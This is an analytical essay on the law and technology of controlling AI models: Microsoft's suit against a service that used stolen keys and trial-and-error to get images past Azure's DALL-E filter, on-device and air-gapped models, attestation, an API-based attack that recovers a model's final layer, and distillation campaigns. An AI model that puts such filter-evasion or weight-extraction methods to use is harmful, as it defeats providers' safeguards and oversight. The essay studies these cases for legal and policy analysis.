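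Microsoft alleges that the group ran a service for people who wanted to misuse DALL-E, OpenAI's image model. Users installed a program called de3u, typed a description of an image and sent it to the group's server. The server forwarded the request to Azure with a stolen key and returned the image. The program also tried to stop Azure from rewriting prompts and told users when the filter had rejected one, so they could learn by trial and error what would get through. Users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

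Microsoft brought seven claims:

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The defendants used its computers without authorisation |
| DMCA, bypassing access controls | They used stolen keys and evaded the filters to reach copyrighted Azure software |
| DMCA, supplying tools | They gave others the means to do the same |
| Trademark law | The images carried hidden data naming Microsoft as their source |
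| Racketeering law | They formed an organised group that committed fraud |
| Trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property) | They burdened its computers |
| Interference with contracts | They used up services that its customers had paid for |

Microsoft quotes its customer agreement at length in its complaint, including a ban on working around technical limits, but does not sue anyone for breaking that agreement, most likely because the defendants had used other people's accounts. They were in much the same position as Ben, who received the weights from Ana without accepting any terms. But unlike a developer whose weights are already on Ben's computer, Microsoft could complain that the defendants had broken into its own machines.

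Henderson and Lemley noted a lack of court cases, and Microsoft's suit is only a partial exception. Its strongest claims concern the stolen keys and would apply even if the defendants had made only permitted images. Microsoft accuses three of the users of unlawful access even though they do not seem to have made any prohibited images.

A provider would have a weaker case against a paying customer who got around the filter from their own account. *Van Buren* would count against a computer fraud claim, and the Copyright Office's position on evading safeguards would count against a DMCA claim. The provider could still sue for breach of contract, but closing the account would be quicker and cheaper.

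Microsoft bases its copyright-based claims on its APIs and on the software that routes and filters requests, not on the weights of DALL-E or any other OpenAI model. The defendants could still object that they only sent requests to this software and never obtained a copy of its code.

In one passage, Microsoft describes its filtering software as a collection of "creative models authored by Microsoft", shaped by artistic and safety considerations. This bears on the disputed question of copyright in weights, because some of the filters are neural networks, whose weights come from training just as a language model's do. A court that accepted this description would strengthen the case for copyright in other models, but it could also decide the claims on the ordinary program code alone.

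The court could help Microsoft without settling any of this. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that the court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let the company seize a website central to the operation. Members of the group began to blame one another, and some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft was preparing to refer members of the group to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

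Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, the company's list of its cases, says the seizure cut off the group's income. It mentions no damages or final judgment, and Microsoft might have trouble collecting any damages from defendants in Iran or Vietnam. Before it sued, Microsoft had ended this use of the stolen keys by cancelling and replacing them, though the group had been able to use them until at least mid-September.

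None of the seven claims requires the model's weights to be secret or copyrighted. Microsoft could have brought almost the same case if the group had used stolen keys to run an open-weight model on Azure. Its legal position and its ability to cancel the keys both came from owning the computers and the software around the model.

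## Models on users' devices and customers' servers, from 2024

Microsoft could cancel the stolen keys because the models ran on computers it controlled. But developers also send closed models to machines outside their control. Apple and Google put language models on phones, and in April 2025 Google announced that businesses could run its larger Gemini models in their own data centres. In both cases the developer still doesn't publish the weights, but it gives up much of its ability to see and stop misuse.

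### Why developers ship closed models

A model on a phone can answer without sending the question to a server, so it works without a signal, avoids network delays and keeps the user's messages on the device. It can also save developers money. A company normally pays for each request its app makes to a hosted model, but requests to Apple's on-device model are free for the developer, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces Foundation Models Framework for Developers to Leverage AI* (2025). The article's example is an education app that makes quizzes from a student's notes.

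Models that run on phones have to be small. WWDC Notes' *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, a summary of a session at Apple's 2025 developer conference, describes Apple's on-device model as best for simple tasks and unsuitable for facts, mathematics and writing code. These weaknesses reduce what Apple would lose if someone copied the weights, since much stronger open-weight models are free to download. They do less to prevent fraud, because writing fifty emails that pose as a bank is a simple task.

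Some organizations want a model on their own servers because they cannot send their data out. The chip maker NVIDIA wrote that customers in government, health care and finance had been unable to use Gemini because of strict rules on security and where data may be kept. Google could sell Gemini to these customers only by sending them the model.

### Language models on phones

In 2025 Apple gave app developers direct access to the on-device language model behind Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. Developers can also fine-tune the model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights for a particular task.

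Google's equivalent, Gemini Nano, runs inside a part of Android called AICore. An app passes its prompt to AICore, which checks the prompt with a safety filter, runs the model, checks the result and returns it. AICore keeps no record of prompts or answers. It has no direct internet access, so a separate open-source program handles downloads.

*An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) explains how Gemini Nano protects users' privacy from the apps they use as well as from Google. A keyboard app that suggests replies would normally need to read the conversation. With Gemini Nano, code in a sealed-off part of the system can read it and pass only the suggestions to the keyboard.

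This is good for privacy, but it means that Google cannot look for patterns of misuse, and the phone has no log to examine after a crime. If an app sends its harder requests to a larger model in the cloud, which Google's *Gemini Nano* page calls hybrid inference, Google might see a fraudster's use of the app for some emails but not others.

### Gemini on customers' own servers

Businesses can run Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud, which Google Cloud says can scale from one server to hundreds of racks. It comes in a connected version and an air-gapped version, which has no link to outside networks. The American company Cirrascale began offering both in April 2026. In an air-gapped data centre, the customer has to do all the monitoring.

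NVIDIA says that confidential computing, built into its Blackwell chips, makes this arrangement possible. According to The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses*, the hardware keeps outsiders from viewing or changing the customer's prompts and protects the model from unauthorised access and tampering. Google's willingness to let Gemini leave its own data centres therefore seems to owe more to better hardware security than to any change in the law.

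### How the locks work

The simplest way to lock model weights is to encrypt the file that contains them. This stops casual copying, but the app needs the key to run the model, and a key stored beside the file gives little protection. A stronger design keeps the key in a separate part of the chip, such as Apple's Secure Enclave, which uses the key without releasing it.

Even then, the phone must decrypt the weights to use them. Some designs therefore run the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of the chip that the phone's main operating system cannot inspect. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for AI on phones, describes designs that put the whole model there and others that protect only part of it. One partial design, NNSplitter, keeps 0.002% of the weights there, and without them the model's accuracy falls to 10%. Partial protection uses fewer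 computing resources but is riskier, and researchers have recovered private weights from some partial designs.

Developers can also use other methods:

- They can obfuscate the model, which means disguising its structure and weights so that a copy is harder to understand or reuse.
- They can tie it to one app. A system called MMGuard makes a model useless without a key derived from that app. It worked on 37 of 43 apps in a test, but made models take 50% to 69% longer to start.
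- They can add a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy later. This proves where the copy came from, which helps in court only if copying it was unlawful.

Huang and colleagues say existing defences give only partial protection, and find that most of them reduce speed or ease of use, or take up more memory. They also say stealing a model is far from trivial when its developer has used their own encryption and file format.

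On a customer's server, the developer can also use attestation, which proves what software a machine is running. When the machine starts, its hardware calculates a short code from the software, and any change to the software would change the code. The hardware signs this code with a key that the manufacturer built in. The developer's system releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the signature is genuine and the code matches a version the developer has approved. The machine then decrypts the weights inside protected memory. In an air-gapped data centre, on-site equipment has to do these checks.

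Attestation could support oversight as well as secrecy. A developer could approve only software that includes a fraud filter, and withhold the key from any machine not running that software. But attestation only identifies the program that is running and doesn't show what the customer uses it for.

### How well apps have protected their models

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran AI models on the phone. The researchers counted a model as protected only if its file was encrypted, which they judged by how random the file's contents looked. By this test, 602 of the apps, or 41%, had no protection. They also used methods they describe as unsophisticated to recover models from 66% of the apps that encrypted their models.

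Most of these models did jobs such as recognising faces or reading identity cards, and were much smaller than today's language models. Several apps often used the same supplier's model, so one failure could affect many products. Eighteen of the recovered models appeared in 347 apps.

A later study, *DeMistify*, suggests that protection remained weak. It tested 1,511 leading Google Play apps and reused the models in 1,250 of them, or 83%. This does not show that protection got worse after 2020, because the study selected its apps differently and the 83% is a share of all the apps tested, not just those with encrypted models.

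*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined the small models that Apple builds into its operating systems for tasks such as filtering text messages and managing the battery. Of 1,137 model files and bundles, 368 contained weights with no encryption that the researchers' software could recognise. The count is approximate because some of these files passed the software's test on samples in which every number was the same. The study did not test the language model behind Apple Intelligence.

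Apple may not think these weights are worth hiding. Its devices check at start-up that nobody has altered the system files, which protects the models from tampering but not from copying. The researchers sent Apple three reports, about a crash and two leaks of internal labels and file locations, and Apple replied that none of these problems crossed a security boundary. The researchers did not report the unencrypted weights as a flaw.

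*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, advises developers to store weights on secure servers rather than on local devices. A developer that wants its model to work offline cannot follow that advice, but it can limit the damage by shipping a small model and keeping its best one on secure servers. Apple and Google both put smaller models on phones than in the cloud, though the limits of a phone's memory and battery would require this anyway.

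### Reverse engineering by the owner of a copy

Under California law, a developer that ships its weights may not have a trade secret claim against a user who breaches a licence's ban on reverse engineering. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel*, Aqua Connect alleged that the defendants had downloaded a trial version of its software, reverse engineered it in breach of the licence, and made a competing product. A federal court in Los Angeles dismissed the trade secret claim. Under California's trade secret statute, reverse engineering alone is not an improper means of getting a secret, and the court held that breaking the licence did not change this, according to Littler's *California Court Finds Obtaining Trade Secrets Through Reverse Engineering Permissible*. The court relied on a California Supreme Court justice's remark that no court had let a company use a "consumer form contract" to rewrite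 the statute's definition.

The law firm Littler expected other courts to revisit the question, because it seemed contradictory to say that people who broke their agreement had obtained the code by fair and honest means. The decision came from a trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it.

Even a simple contract claim may fail. Henderson and Lemley describe American courts as split on whether companies can enforce bans on reverse engineering. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), a federal appeals court held that copyright law overrode a state law supporting such bans. Another federal appeals court enforced such a ban in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003).

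Suppose Ana recovers the weights of a model on her phone, in breach of the terms, and gives them to Ben. If a court follows *Aqua Connect*, neither of them has misappropriated a trade secret, and the developer has at most a contract claim against Ana. If the court treats Ana's breach as improper, the developer can also sue Ben, provided he knew or should have known how she got the file.

Ana might argue that the weights were too easy to obtain to be a trade secret, and the success rates in the phone studies would support her. Encrypting the file would help a developer show that it had kept the weights secret, while a developer with an unencrypted model on millions of phones would struggle to show this.

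Unlike a phone owner, a business that hosts a closed model usually signs a negotiated agreement to keep the weights confidential, and breaking that agreement counts as improper means under trade secret law. If an insurer's employee copied the weights and sold them to a rival, the developer could probably sue both the employee and the rival. Trade secret law therefore gives developers more reason to trust business customers with their weights than to trust phone owners with them.

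### Breaking the lock

The DMCA's ban on bypassing access controls might help the developer against Ana, because an encrypted model on a phone has an access control, unlike a file that anyone can download. A separate rule bans tools for getting around measures that limit copying or other uses of a work, but not the act itself. But if bare weights have no copyright, Ana can decrypt them without breaking either rule.

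A developer could try to solve this by putting something copyrighted, such as the software that runs the model, behind the same lock, so that anyone who opens the lock also gets access to the software. Microsoft similarly relied on the programs around the model in its suit over stolen keys. A court might accept this approach, or it might decide that the developer was using a little ordinary code to protect a file that Congress had left unprotected.

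The developer could instead argue that the weights contain copyrighted text. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) considers the theory that weights are a compressed version of the training data, so that copyright in the data would extend to the weights. But most of that copyright belongs to the people who wrote the texts. Under the DMCA, an access control has to work with the copyright owner's authority, and a novelist who is suing the developer is unlikely to have given that authority.

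### What oversight remains on the device

A model's developer can still build refusals and filters into the product. Google trains Gemini Nano to avoid harmful answers, adds safety examples when it fine-tunes the model for a particular app, and filters prompts and results. Apple provides built-in guardrails and advises app developers to add their own instructions and limits on what users can enter.

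These measures can stop a request, but nobody reviews the person who made it, so a user can keep rewording the request until a version gets through.

A skilled owner might also interfere with the safeguards. On a test device whose protections they had already disabled, Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes of a model that predicts whom the user will contact, which changed its output for seven of eight test inputs. They saw no check that would have caught the change while the device was running. A safety filter stored on the same device could have a similar weakness, though the model they changed was not a safety filter and most people would not go to such trouble.

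Apple also makes rules for app developers. According to Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*, anyone who uses the company's on-device model must follow Apple's acceptable use requirements and maintain "reasonable guardrails" to support them. Apple's agreement (2025) for companies that write apps for their own staff defines an adapter as something that fine-tunes the model for a purpose those requirements permit.

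Apple can enforce such rules against an app much more easily than against a user. If an app advertises that it writes convincing fake messages from banks, Apple can see this without reading anyone's prompts and can remove the app from its store. Removal stops new downloads from the store, though copies already on phones may keep working. If a fraudster writes the same messages with an ordinary note-taking app, Apple has no reason to investigate the app.

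Updates give the model's developer some further control. Google manages new versions of Gemini Nano through AICore, so it can improve a filter without waiting for each app to change. Apple requires app developers to keep their adapters compatible with the current model, and warns that an app may otherwise stop working with the current operating system.

In its usage terms for Apple Intelligence, Apple reserves the right to suspend people for abusive, fraudulent or illegal use. It may judge this from the volume, frequency and complexity of requests, and from patterns of use. Apple could notice someone who automates thousands of requests this way, but fifty emails would probably look like ordinary use.

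### Private Cloud Compute

When a request is too demanding for the phone, Apple can send it to Private Cloud Compute, a system it introduced in 2024. Apple keeps control of the model, as any provider of a hosted model does, but it designed the system so that its own staff cannot see the requests. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a request travels:

1. The phone asks for a set of available machines. Its request does not identify the user, and a relay that another company operates hides the phone's internet address.
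2. The phone checks each machine's certificate and uses attestation to confirm that the machine runs software listed in a public log. If the check fails, the phone sends it nothing.
3. The phone encrypts the prompt so that only the machines that passed can read it.
4. One of them decrypts the prompt, runs the model and returns the answer.
5. The machine deletes the user's data. It has no general logging system, and Apple's engineers have no remote way to look inside.

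Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can check whether it does what the company promises. By contrast, most zero data retention arrangements require the customer to take the provider's word that it is not keeping the prompts.

The machine has to read the prompt unencrypted. Computing on data that stays encrypted would avoid this, but the security firm Trail of Bits noted in *PCC* (2024) that the method could not yet handle large language models. The firm still called Apple's design "exceptional".

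Apple can withdraw a model from Private Cloud Compute, train it to refuse some requests, or run a filter on the server. But its employees cannot read a suspicious conversation, and Apple cannot link a user's requests over time because each carries a single-use credential that shows the request is valid without revealing who sent it. Apple therefore could not have found an account like the one OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It could presumably limit how many credentials each device receives, which would slow down a spammer without revealing what the spammer sent.

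Apple also limits which app developers may use Private Cloud Compute. In *I did well on iOS a decade ago*, a 2026 discussion on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer said that developers can use the on-device model without limit but must meet certain criteria to use Private Cloud Compute. The developer who started the discussion was ineligible because an old app had too many downloads, so at least one criterion concerns size rather than the risk of misuse.

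In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, using NVIDIA's confidential computing. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says phones will trust only software Apple has approved, wherever it runs. For parts that could leak users' data, attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so a flaw in one company's hardware should not defeat it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview period.

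The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that hardware like this can protect Apple's proprietary models as well as users' data. Apple can therefore keep its weights secret on another company's computers while neither company reads the prompts. Apple could have monitored its users because it hosted the models, but it chose not to, and that choice did not weaken its trade secrets.

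### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

OpenAI has argued for hosting for almost the opposite reason, saying that it lets a company enforce limits on a powerful customer. In February 2026 it agreed to provide models for classified work by the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that the deal came days after a public standoff between the department and Anthropic.

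OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company will not allow: mass surveillance within the United States, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It says that other developers have relied mainly on usage policies to prevent such uses in national security work. OpenAI would instead provide its models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as one inside a drone). It would also run and update its own classifiers and involve staff with security clearance. The company says this lets it verify for itself that the department respects the limits.

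Anthropic had publicly explained why it doubted that similar limits would hold in the contracts it had seen. OpenAI replied that the department already regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal, and that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device.

The second reply is persuasive for a drone that must keep working after it loses its connection. It is weaker for a drone that stays connected, because the drone or its control centre could send images to a hosted model and act on the answers. OpenAI's classifiers and staff would then have to recognise this use.

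The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The government could loosen that limit by changing the policy. OpenAI says the contract guards against this by referring to the laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed it.

Cloud-only access does even less to prevent surveillance, because an analyst can do it from a desk. On 2 March, OpenAI announced additional wording that bans deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI might detect a breach, but a request to sort phone locations could look the same whether the phones belonged to foreign soldiers or to Americans.

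OpenAI's stated reason for staying in the cloud is control over how its models are used, not protection of its weights. Google is subject to the same American law but offers government customers an air-gapped version of Gemini, so the law alone cannot explain OpenAI's choice.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms. That threat would be more credible if OpenAI hosted the model, because a customer with its own copy of the weights could keep using them. But OpenAI does not say who operates the computers in the classified network. If the government or one of its contractors does, OpenAI might need their cooperation to switch the model off.

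## Copying and theft of hosted models, from 2025

Hosting a model gives the provider control over its use only while nobody else has the model or one nearly as good. The provider can lose that control in three ways. Someone can steal the file of weights. A customer can work out some of the weights by sending carefully chosen requests. A competitor can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Since 2025, most of the public dispute has been about distillation, where the provider's legal position is also weakest.

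### Theft of the file

Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the provider's filters or account checks. American trade secret law gives the provider good protection against both the thief and any company that knowingly buys the stolen file.

Employees are an obvious risk. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

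In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching xAI's staff and encouraging them to bring confidential information, including source code. Federal judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again, permanently, on 15 June. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin held that asking new employees about their past work does not amount to encouraging theft. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former senior engineer to reveal anything confidential about xAI's chatbot, or knew that the engineer might have done so.

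A company that found its weights on a rival's servers would have much better evidence than xAI had. Knowledge of how to train a model is harder to protect, because it is difficult to prove which remark in an interview revealed a secret.

### Recovering weights through an API

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) described the first attack to extract exact weights from commercial language models by querying them. The attack exploits the last step of the model's calculation. By that step, the model has condensed the text so far into a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. It multiplies this list by a final grid of weights to get a score for every word fragment in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. Because all the scores are calculated from the much shorter list, they contain much less independent information than their number suggests.

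Consider a toy model that condenses text into an internal list of two numbers and uses them to score the five fragments in its vocabulary. Every list of five scores is a mixture of the same two lists in different proportions, so once an observer has the scores for two different prompts, the scores for any third prompt will be a combination of them. The observer can conclude that the internal list has two entries. When researchers tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model, new prompts stopped adding information after about 2,048, the true length of that model's internal list.

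The same calculation also recovers the final grid, but not exactly. If the true grid is W, the attacker gets W multiplied by an unknown square grid, G. The result is like a map that someone may have rotated or stretched, which still shows all the relationships between places but not the original orientation.

OpenAI's API showed customers the probabilities of only the five most likely fragments. It also let customers raise or lower the scores of fragments they chose, for example to keep an answer within a fixed set of words. By combining the two features, the researchers could read the other fragments' scores a few at a time.

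With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the length of the internal list in gpt-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI asked them not to publish that length. They did not extract that model's final layer, but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version.

The final layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, on which Carlini and colleagues also tested the method, it has 4,096 times 32,000 weights, or about 131 million, which is 2% of the total. They saw no obvious way to extract the other layers and no immediate practical use for the one they had.

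The team warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. The paper discusses several defences. A provider could refuse requests that use both features at once, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive, or it could add random noise to the scores. Either change would make the API less useful to honest customers. Researchers had used the score adjustments, for example, to control a model's output and to imitate fine-tuning. A provider could instead limit suspicious queries, but to catch an attacker with several accounts it would have to pool all its customers' requests, which would put their privacy at risk.

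### How distillation works

Distillation copies what a model does without copying its weights. Suppose a company wants its own model, the student, to repair faulty computer programs as well as Claude, the teacher. The company has already trained the student on ordinary text and code. It then takes four steps:

1. It prepares many thousands of faulty programs, each with a request to repair it.
2. It sends them to Claude and saves the answers.
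3. It runs the repaired programs and discards those that still fail.
4. It trains the student on the remaining pairs of request and answer, adjusting the weights until the student scores the teacher's words highly.

The teacher can also grade several repairs that the student writes, and training then pushes the student towards the kind that scored best. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that a competitor can learn even more by asking the teacher to explain its grades, because the explanation reveals how the teacher recognises errors and weighs different qualities.

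Written reasoning is valuable for a similar reason. If a teacher model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing that 17 times 20 is 340, 17 times 4 is 68, and the sum is 408, the student model can learn a method that applies to other numbers, rather than just the answer to one problem.

The student does not receive the teacher's weights or training data, and it improves mainly on the kinds of task its makers asked the teacher about. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, has said such copies do not match the full capabilities of the American originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The student's makers still need a decent model to start from, enough chips to train it, and new answers whenever a better teacher comes out.

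Some of the companies that US developers accuse of distillation, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish their models' weights. If the accusations are right, abilities once available only through a monitored API are now partly available in models that people can run without monitoring, even though the original weights never left the provider's servers.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025. According to the law and policy site Just Security, many people called it a Sputnik moment for American AI because DeepSeek seemed to have caught up cheaply. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had built R1 partly by distilling ChatGPT's answers. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and used software to collect the model's output.

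The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
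| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using tools and computers, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools in tasks with many steps |

Anthropic attributed the accounts to these companies using network addresses, details attached to the requests, and reports from other firms. It says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It noticed MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

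Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion. It competes with these companies, and it used the findings to argue for the limits on chip exports to China that it already supported. Google also reported an attack, involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to the national security site Lawfare.

In a 10 June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a still larger campaign, involving more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Euronext, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

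That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A provider that looked at each account separately might see nothing odd. Anthropic describes a typical prompt as one in which the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. The prompt is harmless on its own and becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

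The US government took up the complaint. In an April memo, Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. In July, a senior White House official said that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to build its model Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

Companies outside China also distill models. Musk, testifying in a separate case against OpenAI, admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Tishler (2026, *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*) reports that Musk called it standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. Developers also routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, which is uncontroversial.

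### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, using resellers and other indirect routes to hide who was sending the queries.

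Based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, the agencies believe that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. Anthropic counted 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total it reported in February, which seems small for a core strategy. Those exchanges may still have mattered a good deal, because the last stages of training need far fewer examples than the first. The agencies may also have had evidence from other providers.

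They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. At ten cents each, those 150,000 exchanges would have cost $15,000, which would hardly change the figure. DeepSeek's larger saving would be what American companies had spent developing their models.

The advisory is more convincing about the general pattern of distillation than about which models were used to train which. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period. DeepSeek released updated versions of its models, so the agencies may have combined several campaigns into one. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI had published that model's weights.

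The agencies add that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the government ordered or coordinated them.

They recommend that US companies do three things:

- Look for unusual prompts, accounts and patterns of use, such as new accounts that reach their usage limit at once.
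- Subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
- Share information with other model providers, cloud companies and resellers, since each may see only part of a campaign.

The third recommendation asks competitors to share information about their customers. SecureWorld points out that the agencies do not specify who should organise this or how the law would protect companies that take part. A bipartisan bill proposed in October would have NIST, the federal standards agency, develop guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

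### Can a model's visible abilities be secret?

As of May 2026, Tishler, a trade secret lawyer, knew of no published decision directly addressing distillation. A provider would first struggle to identify the secret, because the student model's makers never obtained the weights and the provider deliberately showed them the answers.

The closest case on hosted software is probably *Turret Labs v. CargoSprint* (2022). Turret Labs made a program for scheduling air cargo shipments and paying the fees, and let the airline Lufthansa Cargo decide who could use it. It alleged that CargoSprint got access by posing as a freight forwarder, reverse engineered the program and built a competing one. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the trade secret claims. The court reasoned that if a secret consists mainly of functions that every user can see, whether the owner took reasonable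 measures to protect it will often depend on who gets access and whether they have promised confidentiality. Turret Labs had not alleged that anyone made such a promise.

The decision does not bind later courts, but a Texas appeals court reasoned similarly in a September 2026 decision about self-driving trucks. CreateAI claimed that the arrangement of sensors on its trucks was a secret, although it had shown the sensors in a presentation to investors. The court compared the sensors to a vehicle's side-view mirrors (Brown, 2026, *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*). Claude's ability to repair programs is visible in much the same way.

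CreateAI also claimed trade secrets in its methods for labelling road images, which had been expensive to develop. The court found the methods of little use to the defendant, whose newer kind of model needed much less labelling. The ruling was only on a temporary injunction, so it sets no general rule about outdated secrets, but it suggests that a developer may have to show that a rival could use the secret it claims.

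Providers have a better precedent in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Each quote was public, but the appeals court in Atlanta held that taking so many could still be misappropriation, because the website permitted people to look up only as many quotes as a human could. The court compared the use of the bot to the aerial photography of DuPont's chemical plant. Tishler thinks a court could easily extend this reasoning to distillation.

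The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the bot that collected the quotes was copying part of an existing database, whereas most of a model's possible answers do not exist until someone asks for them. Second, an API is meant for software, so a company that sells access to one has little basis for objecting to automated use, though it can object if a customer lied about who they were.

Some lawyers define the trade secret more broadly, as everything the model has learned, which the owner makes available only through controlled access. But someone who tastes a soft drink and devises a recipe with a similar flavour has not taken the original recipe, and the same could be said of someone who trains a similar model on the original's outputs. A court would have to decide whether collecting a few million outputs makes a difference.

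### False names and broken terms

Trade secret law allows reverse engineering, and paying for an API to study how a model behaves closely resembles it. Providers can reply that distillers broke their terms. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its output to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's have similar restrictions. Tishler considers it unsettled whether breaking such terms makes reverse engineering an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. The *Aqua Connect* decision would count against the provider, because it held that breaching a licence did not make reverse engineering improper under California's statute.

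A distiller who opens accounts under false names, as in the campaigns that Anthropic describes, would be in a worse position than a company that bought access openly and then trained on the answers, because the federal statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. But using improper means does not make the information secret. Turret Labs lost its case even though CargoSprint had allegedly lied to get its login.

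A contract claim does not require a trade secret, but federal copyright law may preempt a ban on using output to build competing models, and the terms may not bind a company that bought its access from a reseller. A provider that won a judgment against a company in China might also be unable to collect it.

Distillation would also be difficult to prove. Tishler imagines a defendant who admits to sending millions of requests but says it used the answers only to test its own model. Testing and distillation look alike to the provider, and the evidence that distinguishes them is on the defendant's computers.

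Tishler also considers a start-up that builds a product on a published model without knowing that its developer had distilled it. Under the federal statute, the start-up could be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had acquired a secret improperly. The September advisory may have made it harder for anyone using Kimi K3 to claim ignorance, though this would matter only if a court found that a secret existed.

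### Which precautions count as reasonable

Even if distillation falls outside trade secret law, the provider must still take reasonable measures to protect the weights themselves. Monitoring and identity checks probably help, but how much depends on what the provider claims as its secret.

Turret Labs had kept its servers in monitored cages and required passwords. The court called this security "largely irrelevant" because Lufthansa could let someone in to see what the program did. Such security is highly relevant to an AI provider's weights, because customers cannot see them. The court also cited with approval an earlier decision that found it enough to encrypt source code and require licensees to keep it confidential.

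The court looked for both identity checks and a promise of confidentiality. For a model's visible abilities, an AI provider can hardly demand that promise, because the abilities show in ordinary answers that customers expect to share. People buy a writing assistant, for example, to send or publish what it writes.

The weights that Carlini and colleagues recovered are somewhere in between. No customer could see them directly, but anyone could have calculated them from scores the API returned. After the researchers published the method, a provider that left its API unchanged would have had trouble arguing that it had taken reasonable care. The law therefore gives providers some reason to narrow what their APIs return whenever someone finds a new leak.

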